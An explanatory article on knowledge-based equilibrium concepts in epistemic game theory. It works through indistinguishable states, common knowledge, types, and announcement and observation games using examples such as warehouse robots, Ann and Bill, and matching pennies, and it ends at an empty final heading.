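# Knowledge-based equilibrium concepts for AI agents that act on partial observations

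## How states an agent cannot tell apart define its knowledge and its type

Epistemic game theory studies agents whose results depend on one another's choices and who have only partial information about their situation and about what the others have seen. A knowledge-based equilibrium is a solution of such a game stated in terms of what the agents know. The phrase has no standard definition. It can mean an ordinary equilibrium in which each agent's private information is a set of situations it cannot rule out. It can also mean a set of strategies whose success the agents can be sure of without using probabilities, or the behaviour that results when every agent follows a rule such as "if you do not know the message arrived, send it again". In all three, an agent knows whatever is true in every situation its observations leave open.

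The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka gave this account its modern form in his 1962 book *Knowledge and Belief*. In game theory, Harsanyi (1967) introduced the idea of a player's "type" in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* to analyse games whose players do not know each other's payoffs. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, brought to game theory the grouping of states that a player cannot tell apart, and used it to define common knowledge. In the 1980s computer scientists, including Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses, applied the same model to distributed systems, where a processor must act on the messages it has received without seeing the rest of the network.

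### Two robots and four states

Suppose two robots work in a warehouse. Robot A's sensor reads whether a door is open, and Robot B's reads whether a lamp is on. Neither robot sees the other's reading. A state is a full description of one way the situation could be, including what each agent has observed, so there are four states.

| | Lamp on | Lamp off |
|---|---|---|
| **Door open** | w1 | w2 |
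| **Door closed** | w3 | w4 |

Robot A cannot tell w1 from w2, since the door is open in both. A's indistinguishability relation links such pairs of states. It splits the four states into two equivalence classes, {w1, w2} and {w3, w4}, which are the rows of the table. Robot B's classes are the columns, {w1, w3} and {w2, w4}. Each class corresponds to what game theorists call an information set, a set of decision points that a player cannot tell apart.

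A statement corresponds to the set of states in which it is true. "The door is open" is the set {w1, w2}. Write [w]_A for A's equivalence class at state w. The knowledge operator K_A takes a statement E and returns the states in which A knows it:

K_A(E) = {w : [w]_A is contained in E}

If E = {w1, w2}, then K_A(E) = {w1, w2}, so robot A knows that the door is open exactly when it is open. K_B(E) is empty because each column contains a state with a closed door. Knowledge of this kind, about the world, is called first-order knowledge.

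The operator's output is itself a set of states, so applying the operator again gives higher-order knowledge, which is knowledge about what others know. The statement "A knows whether the door is open" is true in all four states. Both of B's classes lie inside that set of states, so B knows the statement in every state. Similarly, A knows in every state that B does not know the door is open.

That last result rests on a substantive assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) points this out for the same four-state structure, with players' choices in place of sensor readings. Robot A has no evidence about what B has seen of the door. A is sure of B's ignorance only because the modeller left out any state in which B has looked. If we add a fifth state, w5, in which the door is open, the lamp is on and B has also seen the door, then B knows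 in w5 that the door is open. A cannot tell w5 from w1 or w2, so in w1 A no longer knows that B is ignorant, although nothing about w1 itself has changed.

Knowledge of this kind is demanding in other ways. Whatever an agent knows is true, and the agent also knows every consequence of what it knows. It always knows whether it knows something. These properties follow from the use of equivalence classes, and they suit a sensor with fixed wiring better than most people or a language model.

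### From "everyone knows" to common knowledge

Everyone knows a statement in a given state if each agent knows it there. Consider "the door is open or the lamp is on", which is true in w1, w2 and w3. Robot A knows it in w1 and w2, and robot B knows it in w1 and w3, so everyone knows it only in w1. But even in w1, A does not know that B knows it, because A cannot rule out w2. In w2 the lamp is off, so B cannot rule out w4, where the statement is false.

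The argument just given follows a chain of states from w1 to w2 by A's relation, then from w2 to w4 by B's. Each link corresponds to one more "knows that". Aumann called one state reachable from another if a chain like this, alternating between the two agents' relations, connects them. A statement is common knowledge at a state if it is true in every state reachable from there. Aumann showed that this is equivalent to the informal definition, that everyone knows the statement, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. We can therefore check for common knowledge with a finite search instead of checking infinitely many conditions. In the robots' case, chains from w1 reach all four states, so only what is true in all four is common knowledge.

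A shared signal can make the statement common knowledge. Suppose both robots hear a buzzer that sounds whenever the door is open or the lamp is on. Both can then tell w4 from the other three states. Chains from w1 still reach w2 and w3 but stop there, so the statement is common knowledge. In w1, each robot already knew that the statement was true, so the buzzer changes only what each knows about the other.

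All of this assumes that the robots know the table itself, including which sensor belongs to which robot. Aumann argued that this assumption loses no generality, because a full description of a state already includes how each person receives information. *Rationality and Knowledge in Game Theory*, however, treats the need for a commonly known model as a fundamental issue. In *Interactive epistemology I*, Aumann (1999) offered an answer using a "syntactic" approach, which starts from sentences about knowledge rather than from a given set of states. But *How canonical is the canonical model?* (1999) showed that when states are built from such sentences, a vast number of different partitions fit them equally well. Common knowledge of the partitions is therefore a further assumption, made outside the formal model. In the warehouse, it means that both robots have the correct wiring diagram and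 that each knows the other has it.

### Strategies, payoffs and equilibrium

The example becomes a game if each robot can choose between lifting its end of a crate and waiting. Each robot scores 2 if both lift while the door is open and the lamp is on. A robot that lifts in any other case scores −1, and a robot that waits scores 0.

With two actions and four states, there are sixteen ways to assign an action to every state, but Robot A can carry out only four of them. It cannot lift in w1 and wait in w2, for example, because it cannot tell those states apart. A uniform strategy prescribes the same action in all states the agent cannot tell apart, and an agent with partial observations can follow only uniform strategies. Harsanyi used the term "normalized strategy" for the same idea, a rule that assigns a choice to each possible state of a player's private information.

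A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per agent, such that no agent gains by changing only its own strategy. Since the scores depend on the state, checking for an equilibrium requires probabilities over states. In a Bayesian game, each agent knows its own private information, called its type, and assigns probabilities to the states compatible with that type. These probabilities usually come from a common prior, a single distribution over states that each agent conditions on its own equivalence class. We assume the prior gives each of the four states probability 1/4.

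Suppose B lifts when the lamp is on and waits otherwise. If A sees an open door, w1 and w2 are equally likely, and lifting yields 2 in w1 and −1 in w2, an average of 1/2. Waiting yields 0, so A should lift. If A sees a closed door, lifting yields −1 for certain, so A should wait. The same reasoning holds for B, so "lift on a positive reading" is an equilibrium. "Never lift" is another, since a robot that lifts alone always loses. These are the only equilibria in which neither robot randomises.

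In w1 neither robot knows that the lift will succeed; each only thinks it has an even chance. Robots that lifted only when they knew it would succeed would never lift, and would end up in the worse equilibrium. Computer scientists call a rule whose conditions test knowledge or belief a knowledge-based program, and the choice between the two tests can affect which equilibrium the robots reach. The first equilibrium also depends on the prior. If the lamp were on in fewer than a third of the cases in which the door is open, lifting on an open door would lose on average, and that equilibrium would disappear.

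Each robot acts only once. Longer games usually add the assumption of perfect recall, which means that an agent remembers all its past observations and actions. Harold Kuhn showed in 1953 that with perfect recall, a plan that is best at the outset is also best at each later decision, judged by what the agent knows by then. Without perfect recall, the initial plan may no longer seem best at a later decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein's example of an absent-minded driver. The driver's home lies off the second exit of a highway (payoff 4). The first exit leads to disaster (payoff 0), and driving past both leads to a motel (payoff 1). At an exit, the driver cannot remember whether it is the first or the second, so a plan made in advance has to prescribe the same action at both. Planning to turn off yields 0 and planning to keep driving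 yields 1, so the better plan is to keep driving. But a driver who reaches an exit and thinks it equally likely to be either one expects a payoff of 2 from turning off. Game theorists still disagree about what the driver should do.

### What a common prior demands

Assuming a common prior rules out some reasonable combinations of beliefs. Suppose A thinks the two readings are unrelated and gives the lamp an even chance of being on whether the door is open or closed. B thinks the readings tend to match, and gives an open door probability 3/4 when the lamp is on and 1/4 when it is off. Each view is reasonable, but no single prior produces both. A's beliefs require w1 and w2 to be equally probable, and likewise w3 and w4. B's require w1 to be three times as probable as w3, and w4 three times as probable as w2. If w1 and w2 are equally probable, B's ratios make w4 nine times as probable as w3,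 which contradicts A's beliefs.

Harsanyi called games without a common prior "inconsistent", and showed in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by ‘Bayesian’ Players, Part III* that a common prior, where one exists, is essentially unique. How often one exists depends on how the agents' classes overlap. Bach and Perea (2023), in *Structure-preserving transformations of epistemic models*, use the robots' four-state pattern to illustrate a theorem by Ziv Hellman and Dov Samet. The links in this pattern form a loop, from w1 to w2 to w4 to w3 and back, and a common prior requires the beliefs around the loop to be consistent with one another. Only a tiny fraction of possible beliefs meet this condition, and a small change to one number is enough to violate it. If A could also see the lamp whenever the door was open, the loop would break, and any beliefs would have a common prior.

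The best-known consequence of the assumption is Aumann's theorem that people with the same prior cannot "agree to disagree": if their probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities are equal. The proof uses the set of all states reachable from the true one, which is made up of whole equivalence classes of A. Because A's probability for the event is common knowledge, it is the same in each of these classes, so it is also the event's probability in the set as a whole. The same is true of B's probability, so the two are equal.

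Two agents can know each other's probabilities and still disagree, as Aumann showed with an example that fits the warehouse. Suppose the prior is still even, but B's sensor is replaced with a cruder detector that shows only whether at least one of the two facts holds (the door is open, the lamp is on, or both). B's classes become {w1, w2, w3} and {w4}. Consider the event that the two facts match, meaning that the door is open and the lamp is on, or the door is closed and the lamp is off. In w1, A gives this event probability 1/2 and B gives it 1/3, and each knows the other's number. But B cannot exclude w3, where A would be unsure whether B's number was 1/3 or 1. The disagreement can therefore persist, because the numbers are not common knowledge.

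The disagreement ends when A and B take turns announcing their probabilities. If B announces 1/3, A learns nothing new about the state, but it becomes common knowledge that the state is not w4. In w3, A would then give the event probability 0. So when A repeats its figure of 1/2, B can rule out w3 and moves to 1/2 as well.

Aumann wrote that when people who respect each other's opinions still disagree, this might be evidence against common priors, though they may simply suspect each other of systematic errors. The assumption can be literally true of artificial agents, since a designer can give two robots the same prior, but agents built by different developers may not share one.

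### From equivalence classes to types

Harsanyi introduced types to avoid an infinite regress of beliefs. A firm that sets its price against a rival has to guess the rival's costs. It also has to guess what the rival believes about the firm's costs, what the rival thinks the firm believes, and so on. Harsanyi combined everything private about a player, including its costs, resources and information about the other side, into one variable, the type. A lottery draws the types at the start of the game. Each player sees only its own type, and everyone knows the odds of the lottery. Nobody has to write down the beliefs about beliefs, because they can be computed to any depth from those odds.

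The robots' equivalence classes can serve as their types without any changes. A's types are "open", which is {w1, w2}, and "closed", which is {w3, w4}. B's classes are its "on" and "off" types. With the even prior, A's open type assigns probability 1/2 to each of B's types, and each of B's types assigns probability 1/2 to A's being open. A uniform strategy becomes a rule that assigns an action to each type. Reinhard Selten suggested to Harsanyi that every type could be treated as a separate player, which would make the warehouse a four-player game. Selten's version has the advantage of working even without a common prior.

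Bach and Perea turned this renaming into a general procedure. Each equivalence class becomes a type, whose beliefs are the agent's prior conditioned on that class. They proved that the procedure preserves all beliefs about beliefs and any common prior. They also gave a reverse procedure, which creates a state for every combination of types and actions. It preserves the same things if one picks a suitable prior.

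Converting a state model into a type model and back does not always return the original. The warehouse example starts with four states, which yield two types per robot. In the other direction, two types and two actions for each robot make sixteen states, including some in which A lifts at a closed door. Converting these states into types again gives each robot four types, because every old type now appears once with lifting and once with waiting. The round trip also merges any states that give every agent the same information and the same action. Bach and Perea attribute the mismatch to the fact that a type model describes only what agents think, while a state model also specifies what they do. They conclude that each procedure reverses the other once the superfluous types and states are removed.

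This is best read as a result about beliefs rather than knowledge. If A could see both the door and the lamp, it would know B's reading in w1, and the corresponding type would give probability 1 to B's "on" type. Converting the type back with the sixteen-state recipe preserves that certainty but not the knowledge, because the recipe puts every combination of B's types and actions into each of A's classes, including combinations to which A gives probability 0. Bach and Perea acknowledge this loss and attribute it to the type model's keeping only the probabilities.

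Their models also leave out facts such as the door's position. They cover games with known payoffs, in which agents are uncertain only about each other's choices and beliefs. In the lifting equilibrium, A's open and closed types have the same beliefs about B. Removing superfluous types would therefore merge the two, even though one should lift and the other should wait. Games whose payoffs depend on the facts need a separate proof that equivalence classes can serve as types, and logicians who study announcements have given one.

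According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory*, some authors call work with state models "knowledge-based" and work with type models "belief-based", although either kind of model can represent both attitudes. The labels therefore don't reliably show whether an equilibrium requires its agents to have knowledge or only certainty. If the prior gives w2 probability 0, a robot A that sees an open door is certain that the lamp is on. This satisfies a condition on belief but not a condition on knowledge, because w2 is still in A's class.

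## Two agents deciding what to announce

Equivalence classes can serve as types even when payoffs depend on the facts. Ågotnes and van Ditmarsch (2010), in *What will they say?*, proved this for public announcement games, in which each agent's only move is one public announcement, made at the same time as the others'. Agents may announce only what they know to be true. Each agent has a goal, usually a statement about who knows what. After the announcements, everyone discards the states in which a speaker would not have known its announcement to be true. An agent's payoff is 1 if its goal is then true and 0 otherwise.

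### Ann, Bill and three states

In the main example, Ann knows whether one fact is true, and Bill knows whether another is. It is common knowledge that at least one of the facts is true, so the example has the same structure as the warehouse after the buzzer sounds.

| State | Ann's fact | Bill's fact | Ann's class | Bill's class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t | true | false | {t, s} | {t} |
| s | true | true | {t, s} | {s, u} |
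| u | false | true | {u} | {s, u} |

If Bill's fact is false, he can work out that Ann's must be true, so his class in t contains only t. Ann can do the same in u. In s, neither knows the other's fact.

Ann's goal is that if Bill knows whether her fact is true, then she knows whether his is true. Bill's goal is the same with the names exchanged. Ann therefore fails only if Bill ends up knowing whether her fact is true and she does not know whether his is.

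At each state, an agent can make only two announcements that differ in content. Ann can tell Bill whether her fact is true, or she can say something empty, such as "it is raining or it is not", which rules out no state. We can call the empty announcement silence. In general, a truthful announcement never rules out the speaker's actual class. An agent with m classes can keep or rule out each of the other m − 1, so the agent has 2^(m−1) possible announcements.

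The next table gives the scores at each state, with Ann's first.

| | t | s | u |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both silent** | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Only Ann tells** | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Only Bill tells** | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| **Both tell** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

For example, if only Bill tells in s, his announcement rules out t, so Ann now knows that his fact is true. Bill still cannot distinguish s from u. Ann's goal is true and Bill's is false, so the entry is 1, 0.

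Each column is a separate game. The game at s has two equilibria, one in which both agents tell and one in which both stay silent, because an agent that tells alone loses a point. But neither agent can use this result when the state is s, because neither knows that it is s. Ann cannot rule out t, where Bill's fact is false and he could not truthfully announce that it is true. Bill has the same problem with u. Nash equilibrium assumes common knowledge of the game, but here neither agent knows which announcements the other can make.

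The agents may not learn the result either. If both stay silent, Ann scores 1 in s and 0 in t, but she cannot tell which score she got. Ågotnes and van Ditmarsch therefore assume an oracle that announces the outcome.

### A single game for all three states

To get a game that the agents do have common knowledge of, Ågotnes and van Ditmarsch combine the games at the separate states into one "induced game". A strategy in this game assigns an announcement to every state. It must be truthful, which means that the agent knows the announcement to be true in that state, and it must be uniform, so it amounts to a function from the agent's equivalence classes to announcements. An agent's payoff is its average score over the set S of all states:

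u_i(a_A, a_B) = (1/|S|) × Σ_w u_i^w(a_A(w), a_B(w))

Here a_A(w) is the announcement that Ann's strategy prescribes in state w, a_B(w) is Bill's, and u_i^w is agent i's score in the game at w.

The average includes states that an agent can rule out. In t, Ann knows that the state is not u, but she still has to consider u. She cannot rule out s, and in s Bill cannot rule out u, so his announcement in s may depend on what he expects Ann to do in u. Averaging only over her own class would also give different games in different states, and the agents would again be unsure which game they were playing.

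An agent with m classes chooses independently in each, so it has 2^(m²−m) strategies, which is 4 for two classes, 64 for three and 4,096 for four. Ann and Bill have two classes each, so each has four strategies: never tell, tell only if their own fact is false, tell only if it is true, and always tell. The table lists totals over the three states, with Ann's first and the equilibria in bold.

| Ann \ Bill | Never | If false | If true | Always |
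|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Never** | **2, 2** | **3, 2** | 2, 1 | 3, 1 |
| **If false** | **2, 3** | **3, 3** | 2, 2 | 3, 2 |
| **If true** | 1, 2 | 2, 2 | **2, 2** | **3, 2** |
| **Always** | 1, 3 | 2, 3 | **2, 3** | **3, 3** |

The eight equilibria form two blocks. In the upper block neither agent tells when their own fact is true, and in the lower block both do. They split this way because both facts are true in s, and s is the only state in which an agent's announcement affects that agent's own score. In u, Ann already knows Bill's fact, so her goal is true whatever anyone says. If she tells in u, her own score doesn't change and Bill gains a point.

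Some of these equilibria are better than others. Each agent gets 2 if both never tell, and the maximum of 3 if both always tell. A strategy is weakly dominant if it does at least as well as every alternative, whatever the other agents do. Dominance does not settle the choice between equilibria, because "Never" and "If false" are both weakly dominant, and agents who use only these two can end up with anything from 2 each to 3 each.

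The scores count only the literal content of what the agents say. In the equilibrium where Ann never tells and Bill tells only if his fact is false, Bill is silent in s, so the table treats Ann as having learned nothing. But if Ann knows Bill's strategy, his silence reveals that his fact is true. Bill's goal then fails in s, and his total drops from 2 to 1, as it would if he always told. Sierra Miranda and Studer (2025), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies*, distinguish "uninformed" models, in which agents do not know one another's strategies, from "informed" ones, in which strategies are common knowledge and actions can reveal more than their literal content. The induced game falls between the two because each agent's equilibrium strategy is a best response to the other's, but the scores leave out anything the agents could infer from knowing those strategies.

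### Equivalence classes as types

Ågotnes and van Ditmarsch turn the example into a Bayesian game by treating each agent's equivalence classes as that agent's types. A type's actions are the announcements it can truthfully make, and the payoffs are the scores in the table of states. The only new element is the probabilities, which each type divides equally among the states in its class. When Ann's fact is true, she gives t and s probability 1/2 each, and when it is false, she is certain of u.

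Textbook Bayesian games usually give an agent the same actions whatever its type, but what Ann can truthfully say differs between her two classes. Brown University's lecture notes *Bayesian Games* (2025) treat such differences in available actions as minor, because a modeller can always add a dummy action that no sensible agent would choose.

In the Bayesian game, every type decides for itself, as Selten suggested to Harsanyi, so there are in effect four players. In the induced game, Ann decides for both of her types at once and considers their total payoff. The theorem is that the two games have the same equilibria.

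The proof splits Ann's total into a part from {t, s} and a part from {u}. Her announcement in one class doesn't affect her scores in the other, and she can change either announcement separately. If a new strategy raises her total, it must raise the part from at least one class, and she could have made that change alone. Conversely, any change that raises the part from one class and leaves the other unchanged raises the total. A type's expected payoff is the part from its class divided by the number of states in the class, and dividing by a fixed number does not affect which announcement is best. So Ann can gain in the induced game exactly when one of her types can gain in the Bayesian game.

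In the table, for example, if Ann always tells and Bill never does, her total is 1, all of it from u. When her fact is true, she scores 0 in both t and s. If she stayed silent in those two states, she would still score 0 in t but would score 1 in s. That would raise that type's expected payoff from 0 to 1/2, and Ann's total from 1 to 2.

In Bayesian games generally, too, a strategy that is best on average before an agent learns its type is also best for each type afterwards. Brown University's notes include a proof. The result requires every type to have positive probability, because a mistake by a type that never occurs does not lower the average payoff. Equal weights on the states meet this requirement.

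Ågotnes, van Benthem and colleagues, in *Question–Answer Games*, defend equal weights with the example of a card game, where no deal is more likely than another after a fair shuffle. Outside card games, however, the number of states can depend on how the modeller chose to describe the situation. Van Ditmarsch and Simon (2022), in *Boolean Observation Games*, ask whether two states that satisfy exactly the same statements should count once or twice. In Ann and Bill's case, an agent's announcement affects its own score only in s, so the same eight pairs are equilibria under any common prior that gives s a positive probability.

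### Having a good announcement and knowing which it is

Ågotnes and van Ditmarsch also give an example in which the weights do matter. It has the same three states but more complicated goals, which produce these scores:

| | t | s | u |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both silent** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Only Ann tells** | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Only Bill tells** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Both tell** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

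Telling is weakly dominant for Ann in s, where silence scores 0 whatever Bill does, and silence is weakly dominant in t, where telling scores 0 whatever Bill does. Ann cannot distinguish s from t, so she knows that she has a weakly dominant announcement but not which one. Logicians say that she has such an announcement "de dicto". She would have one "de re" if the same announcement were weakly dominant in every state of her class.

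An agent that has to act needs de re knowledge. *Reasoning about Knowledge and Strategies* (2014) explains that, for strategies in general, an agent may know de dicto that it has a winning strategy and still be unable to carry it out. *Intelligence in Strategic Games* (2019) gives a wartime example in which the British know from an intelligence report that they have a way to save a convoy, but don't know what it is.

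Because Ann is uncertain, her best choice also depends on the probabilities. If Bill never tells, telling when her fact is true gains her a point in s and loses her one in t. With equal weights she breaks even, so it is an equilibrium of the induced game for both agents to choose "Never", which gives each of them 2 out of 3. But if s is slightly more likely than t, Ann does better by telling, and the equilibrium disappears. The same happens if the modeller splits s into two states with no relevant difference and still weights all states equally.

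### Goals that never require ignorance

An agent with a positive goal always knows what to do. A goal is positive if one can state it without denying that anyone knows something. The goal "Ann knows whether Bill's fact is true" is positive. The conditional goals in the first example are not, because one way for Ann to achieve hers is for Bill to remain ignorant.

Once a positive goal becomes true, further announcements cannot make it false, because announcements only remove states. An agent that knows a fact still knows it when its class shrinks.

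Ann's most informative announcement states everything she knows and leaves only the states in her own class. Any other truthful announcement leaves those states and possibly others. So if another announcement would achieve her positive goal, given what Bill says, the most informative one would too, which makes it weakly dominant. It depends only on what she knows, so it is the same throughout her class, and she therefore has a weakly dominant announcement de re.

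An agent can know its best announcement and still not reach its goal. If Ann's goal is to learn Bill's fact, telling everything and staying silent are both weakly dominant, and whether she learns it depends entirely on what Bill announces.

Many goals are not positive. Van Ditmarsch and Simon call the positive case "rather restricted", since an agent with a positive goal never wants anyone to stay ignorant. A bank that texts a confirmation code to a customer, for example, wants the customer to know the code but an eavesdropper to stay ignorant of it.

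The guarantee also fails when agents ask questions instead of making announcements. Ågotnes and colleagues studied games in which each agent picks a question that the other must answer truthfully. With a positive goal, every state has a best question, one that reveals as much as possible of what the other agent knows. But the best question can differ between states that the questioner cannot tell apart. For example, if Bill holds one of three cards, "Do you have the ace?" reveals his card only if he has the ace.

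### Equilibrium in every state

Because an equilibrium involves several agents, Ågotnes and van Ditmarsch argue that knowing one de re requires common knowledge of it. They define a Nash equilibrium de re as a list of sentences, one per agent, that is an equilibrium of the game at every state. They prove that every sentence in such a list is uninformative, and conclude that agents can never have common knowledge of an equilibrium in which any agent says something informative.

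If Ann's sentence is part of an equilibrium in every state, she must be able to announce it truthfully in every state, so it rules out no state.

As Ågotnes and van Ditmarsch note, the argument doesn't use payoffs or best responses, so the result applies to any other equilibrium concept too. The result follows entirely from requiring an agent to announce one fixed sentence that is true in every state. Ann cannot say "my fact is true" in u, but she can follow the rule "tell whether your fact is true" in every state. The strategies of the induced game are rules of this kind.

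The impossibility disappears if we allow rules. In the first example, each of the eight equilibria prescribes announcements that form an equilibrium of the game at every state, and seven of them involve informative announcements. Since the induced game is common knowledge, these equilibria can be common knowledge too. Ågotnes and colleagues themselves use "de re" in this looser way for agents with positive goals who each say everything they know, although what they say varies with the state.

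Economists call a set of strategies like this an ex-post equilibrium, meaning that no agent would want to change its action even after learning everyone's type. It does not depend on probabilities, so the weights made no difference in the first example.

The condition is strict, and meeting it does not ensure a good outcome. Brown University's notes include a game that has no ex-post equilibrium. Ågotnes and van Ditmarsch's example with the more complicated goals has three ex-post equilibria in which neither agent randomises. Ann totals 2 and Bill 1 in the first, Ann totals 1 and Bill 2 in the second, and both total 0 in the third. If both agents stay silent, each totals 2, but this is not an ex-post equilibrium because in s either agent would gain by telling.

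### Full disclosure when silence is safer

In a final example, Ågotnes and van Ditmarsch return to the conditional goals but use all four states of the warehouse, with no buzzer. Neither agent can now work out the other's fact in advance, and the game is the same in every state. Both agents score 1 unless exactly one of them tells, in which case the one who tells scores 0. The totals over four states are:

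| Ann \ Bill | Never | If false | If true | Always |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Never** | **4, 4** | 4, 2 | 4, 2 | 4, 0 |
| **If false** | 2, 4 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 4, 2 |
| **If true** | 2, 4 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 4, 2 |
| **Always** | 0, 4 | 2, 4 | 2, 4 | **4, 4** |

Ann gets 4 if she never tells, whatever Bill does. If she always tells, she gets 4 only if Bill always tells too, and less otherwise, so never telling weakly dominates always telling. It is still an equilibrium for both agents to always tell, because an agent that is certain the other will tell loses nothing by telling. But this equilibrium is fragile, because even a small chance that Bill never tells makes never telling the better choice for Ann.

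This is because the goals penalise an agent for being the only one left uninformed but don't reward it for learning anything, so shared ignorance is worth as much as shared knowledge. If both agents instead had the positive goal that each should know the other's fact, telling would weakly dominate silence, and mutual silence would be the fragile equilibrium.

Taking turns would not solve the problem under the original goals. If Ann tells first, Bill knows her fact and scores 1 whether or not he replies, so she still takes a risk. Ågotnes and van Ditmarsch left sequential announcements to future work. *Dynamic Epistemic Logic Games with Epistemic Temporal Goals* (2020) covers agents who take turns making public announcements, and shows that finding strategies to achieve the agents' goals is PSPACE-complete. The memory needed grows only moderately with the size of the problem, but the time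 may grow enormously.

Ann would no longer take a risk if Bill could truthfully disclose beforehand that he will reply. Artemov and Prud'homme (2026) show in *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* that such disclosures about one's own future moves can also harm the player who hears them. In their simplest example, a cautious player chooses left or right, and an opponent then picks one of two outcomes on that side. The left outcomes are worth 0 and 2 to the cautious player, and the right outcomes are worth 1 and 3. The cautious player judges each side by its worst outcome and so goes right, where the opponent's best choice gives the cautious player 3 and the opponent 2.

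The opponent can do better by truthfully disclosing that, if the cautious player goes left, it will pick the outcome worth 2 to the cautious player. Going left now guarantees 2, so the cautious player goes left, and the opponent gets 3. The disclosure raises the cautious player's guaranteed payoff from 1 to 2 but lowers its actual payoff from 3 to 2. A longer game in which each player moves n times, with two options each time, has 4^n possible outcomes. Artemov and Prud'homme prove that the opponent needs at most n disclosures to bring about any outcome that disclosures of this kind can induce.

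## Games of revealing facts without probabilities

The induced game averages each agent's score over all states, so it depends on how much weight each state gets. Van Ditmarsch and Simon designed Boolean observation games to avoid such weights. Each player privately observes some yes-or-no facts and chooses which of them to reveal to which other players. Players reveal at the same time, and they cannot lie or change the facts. Everyone sees who reveals which fact to whom, but only the recipient is told whether the answer is yes or no.

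A player's goal is a statement about the facts and about who knows what. The player wins (1) if the statement is true after the revelations and loses (0) otherwise. Strategies are uniform, so what a player reveals can depend only on the facts it has observed.

### Comparing lists of wins and losses

For a player that cannot tell two states apart, a strategy yields a list of results rather than a single score, with one entry for each state in the player's class. With two states, the possible lists are 00, 01, 10 and 11, where 10 means a win in the first state and a loss in the second. The list 11 is better than 00, but whether 10 is better than 00 depends on the definition of "better", and Van Ditmarsch and Simon give four.

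| Rule | A list is better than another if | Applied to 00, 01, 10 and 11 |
|---|---|---|
| **Optimist** | its best entry is higher | 01, 10 and 11 are equally good, and each beats 00 |
| **Pessimist** | its worst entry is higher | 11 beats the other three, which are equally good |
| **Realist** | it has more wins | 11 beats 01 and 10, which are equally good, and both beat 00 |
| **Maximal** | it has a win in some state where the other has a loss | 11 beats the other three, all three beat 00, and 01 and 10 beat each other |

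A set of strategies is an equilibrium under one of these rules if no player, in any of its classes, can get a better list by changing only its own strategy. The realist rule gives the same ranking as averaging with equal weights. Under the maximal rule, 01 and 10 each count as better than the other, so the rule doesn't produce a ranking. A player with one of these lists will always want to switch if the other is available.

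### Whether to declare love

In the first example, Tony and Maria each know whether they love the other, but not whether the other loves them. Each can tell the other their feelings or stay silent. They share a goal, and in each state only one combination of moves achieves it.

| State | Tony's winning move | Maria's winning move |
|---|---|---|
| **Both in love** | tell | tell |
| **Only Tony in love** | stay silent | tell |
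| **Only Maria in love** | stay silent | stay silent |
| **Neither in love** | tell | stay silent |

Tony should tell if their feelings match, and Maria should tell if Tony is in love. So the right move for each depends on something only the other knows. Each has four strategies, which makes sixteen pairs. The next table shows how many of the four states each pair wins in. The equilibria under the optimist and realist rules are in bold.

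| Tony tells \ Maria tells | Never | If in love | If not in love | Always |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Never** | 1 | 0 | **2** | 1 |
| **If in love** | **1** | 1 | 1 | **1** |
| **If not in love** | **1** | 1 | 1 | **1** |
| **Always** | 1 | **2** | 0 | 1 |

Under the pessimist rule, all sixteen pairs are equilibria. If Tony is in love, telling is wrong in one of the states he cannot rule out and silence is wrong in the other. Whatever he does, he risks losing, so he has no reason to change. The same is true if he is not in love, and for Maria in either case.

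The optimist and realist rules agree here because no list contains more than one win. Suppose Maria tells only if she is in love. If Tony is in love, telling gives him a win in one state, while silence gives him a win in neither (00), so he should tell. Similar reasoning for the other cases leaves six equilibria.

Two of the six are also equilibria under the maximal rule. If only one player makes the wrong move in some state, that player could have won by changing it. If both make the wrong move, neither could have won by changing their own move alone. So in each state of a maximal equilibrium, the players must both be right or both be wrong. In the first such equilibrium, Tony always tells and Maria tells only if she is in love, so they win whenever their feelings match. In the second, Tony never tells and Maria tells only if she is not in love, so they win whenever their feelings differ.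 In the story they are both in love, so they both declare it in the first equilibrium and both stay silent in the second.

These counts differ from the published solution, which gives sixteen equilibria under each of the first three rules and none under the maximal rule. Van Ditmarsch and Simon argue that every list contains a win and a loss. But if Maria never tells and Tony is in love, he loses in both states. Also, a loss rules out a maximal equilibrium only if someone could have avoided it alone. They make this point about the state in which both are in love, where mutual silence is a losing equilibrium.

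### Two hidden pennies

The second example has two players, Odd and Even. Each shakes a penny under a cup, looks at it privately and decides whether to show it to the other. Even wins if both or neither of them end up knowing how the other's penny landed, and Odd wins if exactly one of them does. Which way the pennies landed doesn't affect who wins.

This game is matching pennies, and it seems to have no equilibrium without randomising. If both players show or both hide, Odd would rather have done the opposite, and if only one shows, Even would rather have done the opposite.

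But a player's choice can depend on its own penny. Suppose each player shows heads and hides tails. When Odd's penny is heads, Odd cannot tell whether Even has heads and will show it, or has tails and will hide it. Showing gives Odd the list 01, and hiding gives 10. Odd faces the same two lists when its penny is tails, and so does Even in both of its classes. The optimist, pessimist and realist rules treat 01 and 10 as equally good, so neither player has a reason to switch and the strategies are an equilibrium.

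Four of the sixteen pairs are equilibria of this kind, one for each way of choosing which face each player shows. The other twelve fail because at least one player ignores its penny. The opponent can then guarantee a win by always making the right reply, but doing so would make the opponent predictable too. The maximal rule allows none of the sixteen, because under that rule a player has reason to abandon 01 for 10 and 10 for 01.

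Van Ditmarsch and Simon point out that the randomness comes from the pennies. To an outside observer, each player shows half the time, which is the usual mixed equilibrium of matching pennies. This holds only if the pennies are fair, which none of the three rules requires. If Odd's penny landed heads nine times in ten, Even could win 90% of the time by always showing, but the original strategies would still be an equilibrium under all three rules.

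As in public announcement games, the goals depend only on what the players literally reveal. If the players knew each other's strategies and drew conclusions from silence, both would always know the state of both pennies, and Even would always win.

### Equilibria that survive learning the state

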